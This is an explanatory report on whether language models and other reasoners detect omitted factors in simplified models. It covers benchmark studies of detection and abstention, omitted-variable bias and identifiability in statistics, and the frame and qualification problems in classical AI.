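# Whether AI systems notice when a simplified model leaves out relevant factors

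## What it means for a model to leave out something relevant

A simplified model describes a situation by keeping some factors and dropping others in order to answer a question. A road map, for instance, shows roads, names and distances but no trees. The rule that a falling stone gains about 9.8 metres per second of speed every second is also a simplified model, which includes gravity but leaves out the air. *Models in Science* (Frigg and Hartmann, 2025), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calls the part of the world that a model represents its target system, and notes that even a scale model matches its target only in some respects. A small wooden car in a wind tunnel, for example, has the shape of the real car but not its material.

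Leaving things out of a model is normal and mostly helpful, since a map that showed every tree would be hard for a driver to use. It becomes a problem when an omitted factor would have changed the answer. Researchers are increasingly studying whether AI systems can notice when this has happened. This matters because people give these systems short descriptions of problems and then act on the answers. Engineers also call the AI systems models, so this report uses "simplified model" for the description of a problem and "language model" for the AI system.

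### Relevance depends on the purpose

A factor is relevant if including it would change the answer or the decision by more than is acceptable for the model's purpose. Falling bodies are a good example because the size of the error is easy to work out. Air resists a moving body with a force of ½ρCAv², where ρ is the density of air (about 1.2 kilograms per cubic metre), C is a drag coefficient that depends on shape, A is the area facing the flow and v is the speed. A body of mass m that has fallen a height h without resistance has v² = 2gh. The ratio of the drag at that speed to the body's weight, mg, is therefore ρCAh/m.

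When a round stone of 200 grams, a little over five centimetres across and with C at about 0.5, falls one metre, the ratio of drag to weight reaches only 0.0066 at the floor. The fall takes 0.45 seconds, of which the air adds about a quarter of a millisecond. From 100 metres, the same stone lands a quarter of a second later and some 14 per cent slower than the airless rule predicts. For a feather of a twentieth of a gram, with ten square centimetres of surface and C at about 1, the rule gives a ratio of 24 after one metre. Drag cannot exceed the weight of a body falling from rest, so the rule fails here. The feather stops gaining speed almost at once and takes about 1.2 seconds to reach the floor. For a parachutist who jumps from 1,000 metres, the rule predicts a landing speed of 140 metres per second, but an open canopy reduces it to about 5.

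Whether an omitted factor is relevant depends on the model's purpose as well as the size of the error. Air resistance lengthens a stone's one-metre fall by a quarter of a millisecond, which doesn't matter to someone testing whether the stone will crack a tile. But a student who times the same fall to measure gravity will get 9.80 m/s² instead of 9.81, so air resistance is relevant if the exercise calls for three digits. The statistician George Box argued in *Science and Statistics* (1976) that since every model is wrong somewhere, scientists should look for what is importantly wrong and not worry about minor errors while there are serious ones.

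### Known and unnoticed omissions

Leaving out the air does little harm partly because physicists know they have left it out. Philosophers call a deliberate step like this idealisation, which *Three Kinds of Idealization* (Weisberg, 2007) describes as "the intentional introduction of distortion into scientific theories". *Puzzled by Idealizations and Understanding Their Functions* (Mäki, 2020) makes awareness part of the definition: an idealisation is false and its user knows it, so it is neither an error nor a lie. An economist who sets a country's exports and imports to zero knows that the country trades. She may mean that trade is negligible for her question, which can be true, or only that the sums are easier without it, or that she will add trade in a later version. Mäki wants modellers to make clear which of these they mean. This matters because easier sums are no evidence that the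 answer would stay the same if the missing factor were included.

An obvious check is to put the factor back and see whether the answer changes. Philosophers call this de-idealisation, and they disagree about whether justifying an idealisation always requires it. Luo and Chua (2026) argue in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization* that the standard account of de-idealisation is itself too idealised, and they defend looser versions of it drawn from the practice of physics.

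None of this helps with a factor that nobody thought of. Mäki contrasts explicit idealisations with the "silent and implicit omission" in all modelling. Only someone who considered the air and set it to zero would know to restore it. Such omissions can also go undetected by checks that look independent. In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, Yang and Wang (2026) wrote engineering problems for AI systems, including some about a steel beam whose two sections meet at a support. The text didn't specify which section's strength applies at the joint. Two solvers with different algorithms agreed almost perfectly on the collapse load, and both used the weaker section's strength, as standard theory requires. With the stronger section's strength, 14 of the 20 supposedly impossible beams become possible. Yang and Wang observe that agreement between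 the solvers could not have exposed an assumption they shared.

### Kinds of gap

What it takes to notice an omission depends on what is missing.

A missing premise is a fact that a question needs but does not supply. If a customer asks what six loaves will cost without giving the price of a loaf, anyone who tries to work out the total will find that the price is missing. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a question as answerable if the information given supports exactly one answer, and under-specified if it supports none or several. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds a count, k, which is the smallest number of further facts guaranteed to settle the answer. Suppose an animal can swim and must be a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle. Then k is 3,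 because we may need to know whether it has gills, whether it lays eggs and whether it has feathers, although if it is the shark, knowing that it has gills is enough.

An unstated condition is a requirement that nobody mentions because everyone is expected to know it. The standard example, which *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) traces to a Mastodon post, is the question of whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The question seems complete, and only someone who knows that the car has to be there to be washed would notice what is missing.

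A hidden variable is a quantity that affects the outcome but appears in neither the data nor the model's variables. Suppose a home baker records flour, water, yeast and time, but not the temperature of the kitchen. The bread rises on some days and not on others because the temperature varies, and the baker can't find that cause by reading the log more carefully. The baker has only the unexplained variation to go on, and has to think of temperature before testing it.

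### Noticing, naming and acting

Much of the research concerns language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to produce more text, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its reasoning at length before it answers. An agent is a language model that acts in steps, using tools such as web search and seeing the results. Researchers compare these systems using benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a fixed scoring method.

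Dealing with a gap takes three steps: noticing that something is missing, naming what it is, and acting on it by changing the answer or behaviour. Acting often takes the form of abstention, which means declining to give a definite answer or asking for what is missing. In experiments, systems can succeed at one of these steps and fail at another.

Huang and colleagues found that language models usually noticed when facts were missing but often couldn't identify which ones. They gave models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, logic puzzles that lacked one or more facts, and asked how many were missing. The models answered "none" less than one per cent of the time. But when asked to pick out the facts that would settle the puzzle, no model chose the exact set in more than 40 per cent of the puzzles that lacked two facts, or in more than 20 per cent of those that lacked three. The first question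 made the gap easier to notice, since asking how much is missing suggests that something is. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) tested deep research agents, which search the web and write reports, on requests with key details removed and no such hint. Every agent most often carried on without explicitly recognising the gap. When the agents did recognise it, they usually stated an assumption and went ahead instead of asking the user.

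Gu and colleagues measured how often two reasoning models recognised that a question was under-specified and how often they abstained from answering. They had another language model read the reasoning that each model wrote out. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking recognised the gap in 52.9 per cent of cases but abstained in 21.1 per cent, so it answered more than half of the questions it had recognised as under-specified. For a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, the figures were 45.3 and 18.6 per cent.

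An AI system can state a problem correctly and still take the wrong action. In one of Yang and Wang's tests, the load on a beam was 30 per cent beyond collapse, and the task was to return four quantities and a status. Anthropic's Opus 5 wrote that the load exceeded the limit, but it still gave a bending moment for a state that cannot exist and set the status to "solved". Three language models together accepted 74 impossible problems with answers of this kind, and the violation was visible in the text of 27 of those replies. On a new set of 40 impossible designs, Opus 5 accepted 21 when it had to give a full answer under a single status, but rejected all 40 when asked only whether the load or speed could be reached. These problems break a limit that the solver can calculate and need not leave anything out, so the results help show whether a system acts on a problem it has identified but provide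 little evidence of how well it notices omissions.

A system can also act correctly without the earlier steps, or at least without showing them. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), the car-wash question was run 20 times under one long prompt; seven replies named the condition, six gave the right answer and only two did both. Huang and colleagues report a similar result on a medical benchmark, where a fairly small language model got roughly 60 to 70 per cent of cases right from the incomplete description alone. A correct final answer is therefore weak evidence that a system noticed the omission.

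### Misses and false alarms

A test of whether a system notices omissions has to include both sound and defective problems and count two kinds of error: misses, where the system overlooks a real defect, and false alarms, where it reports one that isn't there. If the test counted only misses, a system could get a perfect score by objecting to everything. For example, a question about the price of six loaves of bread doesn't rule out a discount or a change of currency. A system that raised every such point would be useless, because its warnings wouldn't show which omissions matter.

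Yang and Wang's results show how much counting false alarms changes the assessment of a system. GPT-6-Luna rejected 19 of 20 impossible beams, which on that measure alone puts it level with some of the best systems they tested, but it also flagged 18 of the 38 solvable problems. Opus 5 raised no false alarms but failed to reject 19 of the 20 impossible beams. The later Opus 5.5 rejected all 20 and flagged none of the solvable problems, so on this task at least, a system can catch impossible problems without flagging solvable ones.

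Training can make a model abstain more often, on well-defined questions as well as under-specified ones. Gu and colleagues taught the DeepSeek model to say whether a question is answerable before trying to solve it. Abstention on under-specified questions rose from 18.6 to 88.5 per cent, while the share of well-defined questions that the model answered fell from 100 to 92.4 per cent. They consider this trade-off acceptable where an unsupported answer is dangerous, as in medicine. Its overall effect depends heavily on how common under-specified questions are. If they make up ten questions in a thousand, those rates mean about seven more justified abstentions and about 75 well-defined questions left unanswered.

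Agents that can ask questions must also judge which missing details are relevant. *LHAW* (2026), a study of long tasks with details removed, found that GPT-5.2 asked for more clarification than it needed in 38 per cent of the trials in which it asked anything, while Google's Gemini models asked too little in 31 per cent of theirs. *Asking What Matters* (2026) describes this skill in programming agents as working out which of the many gaps they could ask about "genuinely block progress".

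What counts as a false alarm also depends on the purpose. In an example from *Knowing What's Missing* (Jain and Garimella, 2025), a language model had to judge whether a text was sufficient to answer how much Metallica earned from a tour. According to the text, the band's earnings rose to $43.1 million in 2004 because of the tour. The model judged the text sufficient in one run, but in another it objected that the figure might include other income. The answer key marks the text as sufficient, although an accountant would probably agree with the objection. Jain and Garimella later changed only the standard for sufficiency, telling their checking system to reject reasonable inferences and accept only explicit statements. Its accuracy on one benchmark rose from 57.6 to 90.2 per cent with the same underlying language models.

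### What different kinds of evidence can show

Results from statistics and logic establish limits on what any reasoner, human or machine, could learn from given data, but they don't show how close a particular system comes to those limits. Experiments on people provide a baseline, without which a score of 40 per cent is hard to interpret. Benchmarks that delete a fact or depend on an unstated condition can be scored exactly because the researcher knows what is missing. However, creating a gap deliberately can leave clues to its presence. In Yang and Wang's earlier set of problems, the stated load or speed alone was almost enough to distinguish the impossible problems from the possible ones, without using any mechanics.

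Some tasks ask an AI system to criticise a statistical model or explore a simulated world with a hidden mechanism. These are closer to research, where nobody tells the researcher that a variable is missing. Out-of-distribution detectors, which flag inputs unlike those a system was trained on, are relevant to whether a system notices that something is missing, but hardly relevant to whether it can name the missing factor. Studies of self-checking, in which a system reviews its own answer without outside feedback, can show whether it finds what it missed the first time.

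## What data can and cannot reveal about a missing variable

A hidden variable can make results scatter, as the kitchen's temperature did for the baker's bread, and it can also make an estimate wrong by a definite amount. Anyone who knows the variable can calculate that error, but someone who has never thought of it may be unable to tell from the data that anything is missing.

### How an omitted variable changes a slope

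Suppose a gardener records how much water each of her plants gets, x, in litres a week, and how much it grows, y, in centimetres a month. She doesn't record how much sun it gets, z, in hours a day. Leaving out constants, growth follows

y = 2x + 3z

so an extra litre of water adds two centimetres and an extra hour of sun adds three. The gardener gives more water to the sunny beds because they dry out faster. In her garden, therefore,

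z = 0.5x + u

where u is random noise that is independent of x. This equation describes how sun and water go together, and doesn't mean that watering brings out the sun. Sun is a confounder here, a variable that influences both a supposed cause (water) and its effect (growth) and so distorts the apparent link between them. Putting the second equation into the first gives

y = 2x + 3(0.5x + u) = 3.5x + 3u

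If the gardener fits a straight line to her records, she will get a slope of 3.5 and conclude that a litre of water adds 3.5 centimetres, although 1.5 of those centimetres come from the sun.

Least squares, the usual method of fitting a line, gives a slope equal to the covariance of x and y divided by the variance of x. If y = τx + γz plus unrelated noise, that covariance is τ times the variance of x, plus γ times the covariance of x and z. Dividing by the variance of x gives a slope of τ + γδ, where δ is the slope from a regression of z on x. The omitted-variable bias is therefore γδ, which in the garden example is 3 × 0.5. *Making sense of sensitivity* (Cinelli and Hazlett, 2020) summarises this bias as the confounder's "impact times its imbalance". Impact is how much the outcome differs with z, and imbalance is how much z differs with x. If either is zero, leaving z out does not bias the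 slope.

An analyst who suspected a problem would probably look at the errors, the gaps between each plant's growth and the fitted line. Here they equal 3u and have no relation to x. A line with the correct slope of 2 would leave errors of 3z, or 1.5x + 3u, which rise with x. Least squares removes that trend by adding 1.5 to the slope. Least squares with a constant term always leaves errors uncorrelated with x, whatever the analyst has omitted, so checking for such a correlation can't reveal a missing variable.

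The line also fits fairly well, accounting for 58 per cent of the variation in growth if x and u both have a standard deviation of 1. Collecting more data only makes the gardener more confident in the wrong slope. The standard error of the slope falls from about 0.3 with 100 plants to about 0.03 with 10,000. With 10,000 plants, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly 3.44 to 3.56, far from the true effect of 2.

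A cleverer test on these two columns would not help, because another garden, where water really does add 3.5 centimetres a litre and the rest is noise, would produce exactly the same data on x and y. *An Axiomatic Approach to Comparing Sensitivity Parameters* (2025) notes that, for regressions in general, the data alone cannot refute the assumption that omitted-variable bias is zero.

### Experiments and second populations

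An experiment would expose the error. If the gardener draws lots to decide how much water each plant gets, water is no longer correlated with sun, and the slope is 2.

That result depends on why z was correlated with x. Suppose z were root depth, and watering made the roots grow deeper. Each extra litre would then add half a unit of root depth, the experiment would give 3.5, and the original regression would have been right about the total effect of watering. The gardener's records of water and growth would look the same in both cases. To know whether 3.5 is a mistake, she needs to know something about why the plants got different amounts of water.

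Data from a second population can also suggest that a variable is missing. In a neighbour's garden the hose reaches only the shaded beds, so the plants with more water get less sun, and z = −0.5x + u. The neighbour's slope is 2 − 1.5 = 0.5. If the two gardeners compare results, water will seem seven times as effective in one garden as in the other, although its effect is 2 in both. They still won't know that sunlight is the reason, because the gardens might also differ in something else, such as soil, that really changes the effect of water.

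Statisticians have turned such comparisons into formal tests, which need assumptions about what can vary between environments. *Falsification of Unconfoundedness by Testing Independence of Causal Mechanisms* (2025) assumes that how people come to receive a treatment and how they respond to it vary independently across environments. An unmeasured confounder can make the two vary together, which the test can detect. The test works only if treatment assignment or the confounder's distribution changes between environments, so data from a single environment are not enough.

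Even data from two environments may not be enough to recover a treatment's effect when a confounder is hidden. *Causal Effect Identification in Heterogeneous Environments from Higher-Order Moments* (2025) studies pairs of environments that differ in a single unknown respect. If they differ in how strongly the confounder affects the treatment or the outcome, the data determine the treatment's effect. If they differ in the random variation of the treatment or of the confounder, the data may leave two possible values for the effect. If both kinds of random variation differ, the data do not determine the effect at all.

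*Detecting Unobserved Confounders* (2026) objects that such methods typically need shifts between environments or extra experimental data, and proposes a test for a single dataset. Any such test has to use something the gardener's two columns lack, such as more variables or a curved relationship.

### When the misfit is visible

Suppose instead that sunlight increases with the square of the water, so that z = 0.5x² + u. Then

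y = 2x + 1.5x² + 3u

and a plot of growth against water curves upwards. A straight line fits it badly, and the gardener can see that.

A standard test for this kind of misfit is RESET, the Regression Equation Specification Error Test, which Ramsey proposed in 1969. The analyst fits the equation, then adds squares or higher powers of its predicted y values to the regression. According to the software company Estima's manual, these additions should not improve the fit significantly if the original equation was right. In *RESET*, Bland (2022) simulated 1,000 observations in which y depended on both x and x², then fitted an equation that included only x. The test overwhelmingly rejected that equation.

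But the gardener can pass the test by adding x² to her equation. The new curve fits, the errors again have no relation to x, and she may conclude that each additional litre helps plants more than the last. Her curve predicts that plants given two litres will grow ten centimetres taller than plants given none, but if she chose at random which plants to water, the difference would be four. She noticed the misfit and removed it without considering the sun, and her data now show no sign that anything is missing. Posterior predictive checks, which compare the real data with data simulated from a fitted model, can also reveal a misfit without identifying its cause.

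When the hidden variable has a straight-line relationship with x, RESET doesn't help detect it. Bland also simulated wages that depended equally on education and ability, with ability raising education as well. The true effect of education was 1, but a regression without ability estimated it at 1.488 in one sample. RESET rejected the model in 4.3 per cent of 1,000 such samples. A test at the usual 5 per cent level would do so about as often if nothing were missing, so in this setting the result can't help show whether a variable has been left out.

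In *Interpretation RESET-Test*, a post to a mailing list for Stata users, the econometrician Jeffrey Wooldridge (2011) gives a short proof. If y depends linearly on x and z, and the average of z is linear in x, then the average of y is also linear in x. Adding powers of x therefore cannot improve the fit, so RESET does not detect that z is missing. Wooldridge calls RESET purely a test of functional form, meaning the shape of the equation.

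Wooldridge's reply also explains why adding a relevant variable can make an equation fail RESET, which had puzzled the person who asked. Suppose y depends on x, z and z², and z is independent of x. A regression on x alone passes. If the analyst adds z but not z², the equation should fail, because it now treats the effect of z as linear. Judged by the test alone, the first equation would look better, even though it leaves out more. Leung and Yu (2000), in *How effective are the reset tests for omitted variables?*, observe that economists had widely regarded RESET as effective at detecting omitted variables in particular, and they use simulations to show where it fails.

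### Quantities that no amount of data can separate

Statisticians call the gardener's difficulty a lack of identifiability. *Think before you fit* (Preston, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2025) defines a model as identifiable if different values of its parameters always give different distributions of data. If two sets of values give the same distribution, no observation of that kind can be evidence for one over the other.

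The simplest case is a model in which two parameters appear only as a product. Suppose a share p of the people who pass a shop notice its sign, and a share q of those who notice it go in. A counter at the door shows that 6 per cent of passers-by go in, so pq = 0.06. Perhaps 30 per cent notice the sign and 20 per cent of those go in, or 60 per cent notice it and 10 per cent of those go in. Counting for another year would give a more precise value for pq but wouldn't separate p from q.

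The difference matters when the owner wants to change something. If she put up a sign that nobody could miss, 20 per cent of passers-by would enter in one case and 10 per cent in the other. Preston and colleagues warn that a parameter with no effect on the data used for fitting can become critical when someone uses the model to predict a new situation. They suggest measuring something else, changing the model or bringing in prior knowledge. The shop owner could, for example, stand outside for an hour and count how many people look at the sign.

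This kind of failure, which follows from the equations and the choice of measurements, is called structural non-identifiability. In practical non-identifiability, the parameters are separable in principle, but the data are too few or too noisy to separate them. More or better data can fix a practical failure but not a structural one. Alsammani (2026), in *A Tutorial on Symbolic Structural Identifiability Analysis of ODE Models in Julia*, says that attaching a neural network to a structurally non-identifiable model doesn't remove the problem.

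The gardener's data likewise determine only the sum τ + γδ, which is 3.5. The true combination, 2 + 3 × 0.5, fits no better than 3.5 + 0 or 0.5 + 3 × 1. The shop owner's equation contains both p and q, so she can work out from it that the counter can't separate them, and software can do the same for much larger models. But the gardener's equation doesn't contain z, so an analysis of its parameters would find that the slope is identifiable, because the analysis takes the list of variables as given.

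### What patterns among several variables can rule out

With three or more variables, data can rule out some explanations. *Causal Persuasion* (Burkovskaya and Starkov, 2026) studies a sender who tries to convince a receiver of a causal story. The sender can't falsify data but can choose which variables to show, so much of the paper is about what the sender can achieve by leaving variables out. Each story is a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. A story is consistent if it implies exactly the correlations found in the data, including those that appear or vanish when one compares only cases with the same value of another variable.

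Most of what data can reveal about causal structure depends on three arrangements of three variables. An example of a chain, a → b → c, is rain wetting a road, which makes cars skid. An example of a fork, a ← b → c, is hot weather increasing both ice cream sales and swimming. In both arrangements the outer variables are correlated, and the correlation disappears among cases with the same b. In a collider, a → b ← c, the outer variables are uncorrelated overall but become correlated among cases with the same b. For example, rain and a sprinkler on a timer both wet a lawn, and if the lawn is wet and it hasn't rained, the sprinkler has probably been on. Data on all three variables can therefore distinguish a collider from a chain or a fork, but not a chain from a fork.

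Burkovskaya and Starkov's first lemma concerns what stays reliable when some variables are missing. In any consistent story about the remaining variables:

- two variables are correlated in the story if and only if they are correlated in the true model;
- if one variable directly affects another in the true model, the story contains a direct link between them.

Leaving out a variable therefore can't create a correlation between unrelated variables or hide a direct link, but it can add a direct link that doesn't exist. If the true structure is the chain a → b → c and b is missing, a and c are still correlated, and both a → c and c → a fit the data. The first skips a step but gets the direction of influence right, while the second is wrong. If the true structure is a collider, a → b ← c, and b is missing, a and c are uncorrelated, so no model that fits the data links them, which is correct.

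The lemma assumes unlimited data and no exact cancellations. In a garden where z = −⅔x + u, for example, the bias of −2 would cancel water's effect, so the slope would be zero and water would appear to do nothing. The lemma excludes this case, but a near-cancellation could easily mislead someone with data on a few hundred plants.

Burkovskaya and Starkov also prove that if a story leaves out variables but makes no false causal claim, revealing more variables can never refute it. This is reassuring about which variable causes which, but not about the size of the effect. "Water makes plants grow" is a true story that leaves out the sun, so revealing more variables would not refute it, but the gardener's estimate of 3.5 would still be wrong.

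Missing variables can make a false conclusion look proven. In one example, an MBA degree has no effect on earnings, and the two are correlated only because ability and social skills increase both. Job experience also increases earnings. A business school shows an employee data on degrees, earnings and experience. Experience and degrees are unrelated overall, but they are correlated among people with the same earnings. This is the pattern of a collider, and the only explanation that fits, using just these three variables, is that degrees and experience both raise earnings. The employee therefore reasons correctly from genuine data to the false conclusion that an MBA raises earnings.

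The data might also include a scholarship lottery, which affects who gets a degree but not what they earn. By the same reasoning, data on the lottery, degrees and earnings imply that high earnings lead people to take degrees. When the data include both experience and the lottery, the two conclusions contradict each other, and no causal explanation that uses only the visible variables is consistent. Someone willing to consider unseen variables could notice the omission from the data alone, by inferring that a hidden variable affects both degrees and earnings. However, the pattern shows only that a confounder exists and where it acts. It doesn't identify the confounder as ability or social skills.

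Considering hidden causes has a drawback, because a hidden cause that affects everything can explain any data. Burkovskaya and Starkov give "God's will" and conspiracy theories as examples. They suggest adding unseen variables only when the visible ones can't account for the data. Under that rule, the contradiction in the MBA example would justify adding one, but the gardener would never consider the sun, because she can explain her data without it.

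### How strong would a hidden confounder have to be?

When data can't show whether a confounder exists, an analyst can still use sensitivity analysis to work out how strong one would have to be to change the conclusion. Cinelli and Hazlett illustrate this with a study of how being injured in an attack on their village affected people's attitudes to peace in Darfur, in western Sudan. On an index from 0 to 1, injured people scored 0.097 higher than others, after allowing for village, sex and several other characteristics.

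A sceptic might say that people in the centre of a village were more likely to be hit and also had different attitudes. Under the formula for omitted-variable bias, if injured people were 25 percentage points more likely to live in the centre, people living there would have to score about 0.4 higher on the index to account for the whole estimate. Cinelli and Hazlett find such a large difference hard to believe in small, fairly homogeneous villages.

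For confounders that nobody has named, they propose a general measure, the robustness value. It is the share of the remaining variation in both the treatment and the outcome that a confounder would have to explain to bring the estimate to zero. If t is the estimate divided by its standard error, and f is t divided by the square root of the regression's degrees of freedom (roughly, the number of observations minus the number of fitted coefficients), then

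RV = ½(√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²)

In the Darfur study, t is 4.18 with 783 degrees of freedom, so f is about 0.149 and the robustness value is 13.9 per cent. *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (2026) explains that if a confounder accounts for less than this share of the remaining variation in the outcome, it must account for more than this share in the treatment to bias the estimate as much, and vice versa. A confounder that explained all the remaining variation in attitudes would need to explain only 2.2 per cent of the variation in who was injured.

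Cinelli and Hazlett judge whether such a confounder is plausible by comparing it with sex, which the study measured. Attackers singled out women for sexual violence, so sex was probably among the strongest influences on who was harmed. A confounder as strong as sex would explain about 12 per cent of the remaining variation in attitudes and 1 per cent in injury, which is too little to reduce the estimate to zero.

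Comparing a hidden confounder with a measured variable can mislead, because omitting the confounder can also distort the measured variable's apparent strength. Cinelli and Hazlett simulated a treatment with no effect and a hidden confounder exactly as strong as a measured variable. The regression estimated an effect of 0.5. An analyst relying on the measured variable's apparent strength would think that an equally strong confounder could reduce the estimate only to 0.31. Their corrected calculation reduces it to zero, the true effect.

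None of these figures shows whether a confounder exists. With x and u both at a standard deviation of 1, the robustness value of the gardener's slope is about 67 per cent. It would be the same in the other garden, where nothing is missing and water really adds 3.5 centimetres a litre. A value this high means that only a very strong confounder could produce her slope if water had no effect, but the sun has still inflated her estimate by three quarters.

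Cinelli and Hazlett decline to set a threshold for a safe robustness value. They say 15 per cent might be reassuring where researchers know how people came to receive the treatment, but not in a poorly controlled study where they don't. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025), a survey of open problems in causal inference, likewise notes that sensitivity analysis usually depends on direct judgements of how large a bias is plausible. Cinelli and Hazlett checked 64 articles that made causal claims without a randomised experiment, published in three leading political science journals in 2017, and found that only four included a formal sensitivity analysis.

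### What has to come from outside the data

In the 1940s the American physician Benjamin Sandler argued that refined sugar caused polio in children. Burkovskaya and Starkov recount that sales of ice cream, cookies and Coca-Cola fell substantially in the town where he practised, and that epidemics came in summer, when children ate more ice cream. Warm weather increased both sugar consumption and polio, since it also brought children together in swimming pools and rivers, where the virus spread. Once someone has thought of the weather, they can easily check whether sugar and polio are still correlated at the same temperature, but they could never have identified the weather from figures on sugar and polio alone.

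Some omissions can't be detected from the data at hand, and recognising them takes either outside knowledge or a new experiment. If the gardener assigned water at random, she would learn that 3.5 was wrong, but not why. To identify sunlight as the missing factor, she has to know something about plants. Applying that knowledge depends largely on the column headings, because a person or a language model can think of sunlight when the columns are labelled "water" and "growth", but not when they are labelled only x and y.

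No statistician could find z in two unlabelled columns, so it would be unfair to fault an AI system for failing to do so. But both can avoid treating 3.5 as the effect of x until they know how x came to vary.

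## What common-sense correction of a model involves

The gardener can think of sunlight only because she already knows that plants need it. Starting in the late 1950s, AI researchers tried something like listing in advance everything that could matter to a task, so that a machine could manage without such knowledge, but they found that the list had no end.

### Why nobody can finish the list

In 1959 John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, described a program that would reason from everyday facts written in logic. Its sample task was to work out how to get from a desk at home to the airport, and it was supposed to deduce that the first step was to walk to the car. *Foundations of scientific research (Foundations of Research Activities)* (2012) reproduces the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel's objection from the discussion that followed. He asked whether the solution didn't also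 depend, "among thousands of other things", on the time, the distance to the airport and the speed of the car.

McCarthy later named one form of this difficulty the qualification problem. Turning the key starts a car only if the battery has charge, there is petrol in the tank and nobody has pushed a potato into the tailpipe. A rule about starting cars would need a condition for everything that could go wrong, and someone can always think of one more. Even a complete list would be of little use, because a driver would have to check every item before setting off.

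The frame problem, which McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969, concerns what an action leaves unchanged. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*, someone paints a red object blue and then moves it from the house to the garden. Anyone would conclude that the object in the garden is blue. A program that only has rules for how painting changes colour and how moving changes position can deduce that the object is in the garden, but not that it is blue, because its rules allow for the possibility that moving the object changed its colour. A programmer can add a rule that moving doesn't affect colour, but almost every pair of an action and a property needs a rule like that. A robot with 100 actions and 500 properties to track would need nearly 50,000 of them.

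Daniel Dennett made the problem famous among philosophers with a story in his essay *Cognitive Wheels* (1984). A robot learns that its spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The battery and the bomb are on the same wagon, and the robot pulls the wagon out to save the battery. It knows where the bomb is but hasn't worked out that the bomb will move with the wagon. Its designers build a second robot that deduces the side effects of its plans. The bomb goes off just after this robot has proved that removing the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. They teach a third robot to tell relevant implications from irrelevant ones. It sits outside the room, identifying and ignoring thousands of irrelevant implications, until the bomb explodes.

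Sorting implications by relevance saves a robot no time if it has to examine each one to do so. Relevance also changes with the task. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, a robot that takes a cup from a cupboard needs to know that it can now fill the cup if it is making tea, but that the shelf is clear if it is cleaning. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that nothing can be excluded in advance. Fast search doesn't solve this problem because, although a search engine can find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins in a fraction of a second, someone first has to suspect that they are relevant to the question.

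Lormand (1998), in *Frame Problem*, considers the philosophers' wider objections "merely superficially related" to the technical frame problem, which logicians have largely solved. In *Reaction to Dennett's 1982 Cognitive Wheels* (1985), McCarthy asks theorists to be clear whether they are proposing a mechanism or "merely describing a few characteristics of what one hopes is a mechanism". By that standard, telling a robot to consider only what is relevant describes the hoped-for result but not how to get it.

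### Assuming that nothing is wrong

Default reasoning means drawing the normal conclusion and withdrawing it if an exception turns up. For example, drivers don't inspect the tailpipe before starting the car. They assume the car will start, and look for a reason only if it doesn't.

In ordinary logic, adding facts never removes a conclusion, because the original proof remains valid, as McCarthy explains in *The Need for Nonmonotonic Reasoning*. If a program had proved that a car would start, learning that there was a potato in the tailpipe could not cancel the proof. Researchers therefore developed nonmonotonic logics, in which new facts can remove old conclusions.

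McCarthy (1980) introduces his version, called circumscription, in *Missionaries and Cannibals* with a puzzle. Three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. He imagines giving the puzzle to someone who suggests walking to a bridge half a mile upstream, which the puzzle neither mentions nor rules out. Once the bridge is excluded, the person proposes a helicopter, and after hearing the official solution, objects that the boat might leak or a sea monster might swallow it.

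Circumscription assumes that the only things of a given kind are those that the known facts require. No fact in the river-crossing puzzle requires a bridge, so we can conclude that there isn't one. The same assumption would rule out oars, which the puzzle doesn't mention either, so McCarthy adds the everyday knowledge that a boat can cross a river unless something prevents it. Since no fact requires an obstacle, the boat can cross. If someone then adds that the boat has a leak, that conclusion no longer follows.

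Defaults can also conflict. Suppose someone tries to push a potato into a car's tailpipe and then turns the key. *Reasoning about Action* (2011) describes two possible outcomes, each with one exception to the normal course of events. In one, the potato goes in and the car doesn't start. In the other, something stops the potato from going in, and the car starts. A program that only minimizes exceptions can't choose between them. The paper's remedy is to distinguish exceptions that have a cause from those that don't. The potato would explain why the car didn't start, but nothing explains why the potato didn't go in.

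Default reasoning doesn't explain what makes an exception come to mind. A reasoner withdraws the conclusion once the potato in the tailpipe is among the facts, but nothing in the logic prompts it to look there. McCarthy recognized this problem. He thought people could take it as a rule that nothing else is involved in a river-crossing puzzle, but that at a real river this is only a conjecture, and a cautious program might look for further facts before acting on it. He also doubted that probabilities would help, because people settle on the normal interpretation before they have thought of a bridge or a sea monster, let alone estimated its probability.

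Unlike McCarthy's programs, language models don't need anyone to write out everyday facts for them. But they can still fail to use a fact available to them, as wrong answers to the car-wash question show.

### The steps of a correction

If one person takes an hour to dig a hole, a simplified model that divides that time by the number of diggers predicts that 60 people will take one minute. Anyone who has dug a hole will doubt this, because 60 people can't fit around one hole. The correction starts with this conflict between the model's prediction and background knowledge.

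The next step is to identify the faulty assumption, in this case that the diggers never get in each other's way. The modeller then adds a factor or changes a rule. If only three people fit around the hole, extra people make no difference and the job takes at least 20 minutes. Finally, the modeller checks the new model's results. Twenty minutes is believable for a crowd, and the model still gives an hour for one person and half an hour for two, which were already right.

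In the terms used earlier, seeing the clash is noticing, finding the faulty assumption and the missing factor is naming, and changing the answer is acting. A system can fail to notice because it has no knowledge that contradicts the conclusion. McCarthy said that expert systems, programs built from specialists' rules, "usually don't recognize their own limitations". His example was MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on bacterial infections. For a patient with cholera, it would recommend two weeks of an antibiotic and nothing else, although untreated dehydration would kill the patient long before then. MYCIN had no way to represent how an illness develops over time, so it couldn't find anything wrong with this advice.

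A conclusion can also be wrong without contradicting common sense. The gardener's estimate of 3.5 centimetres per litre is plausible, so she has no common-sense reason to correct it.

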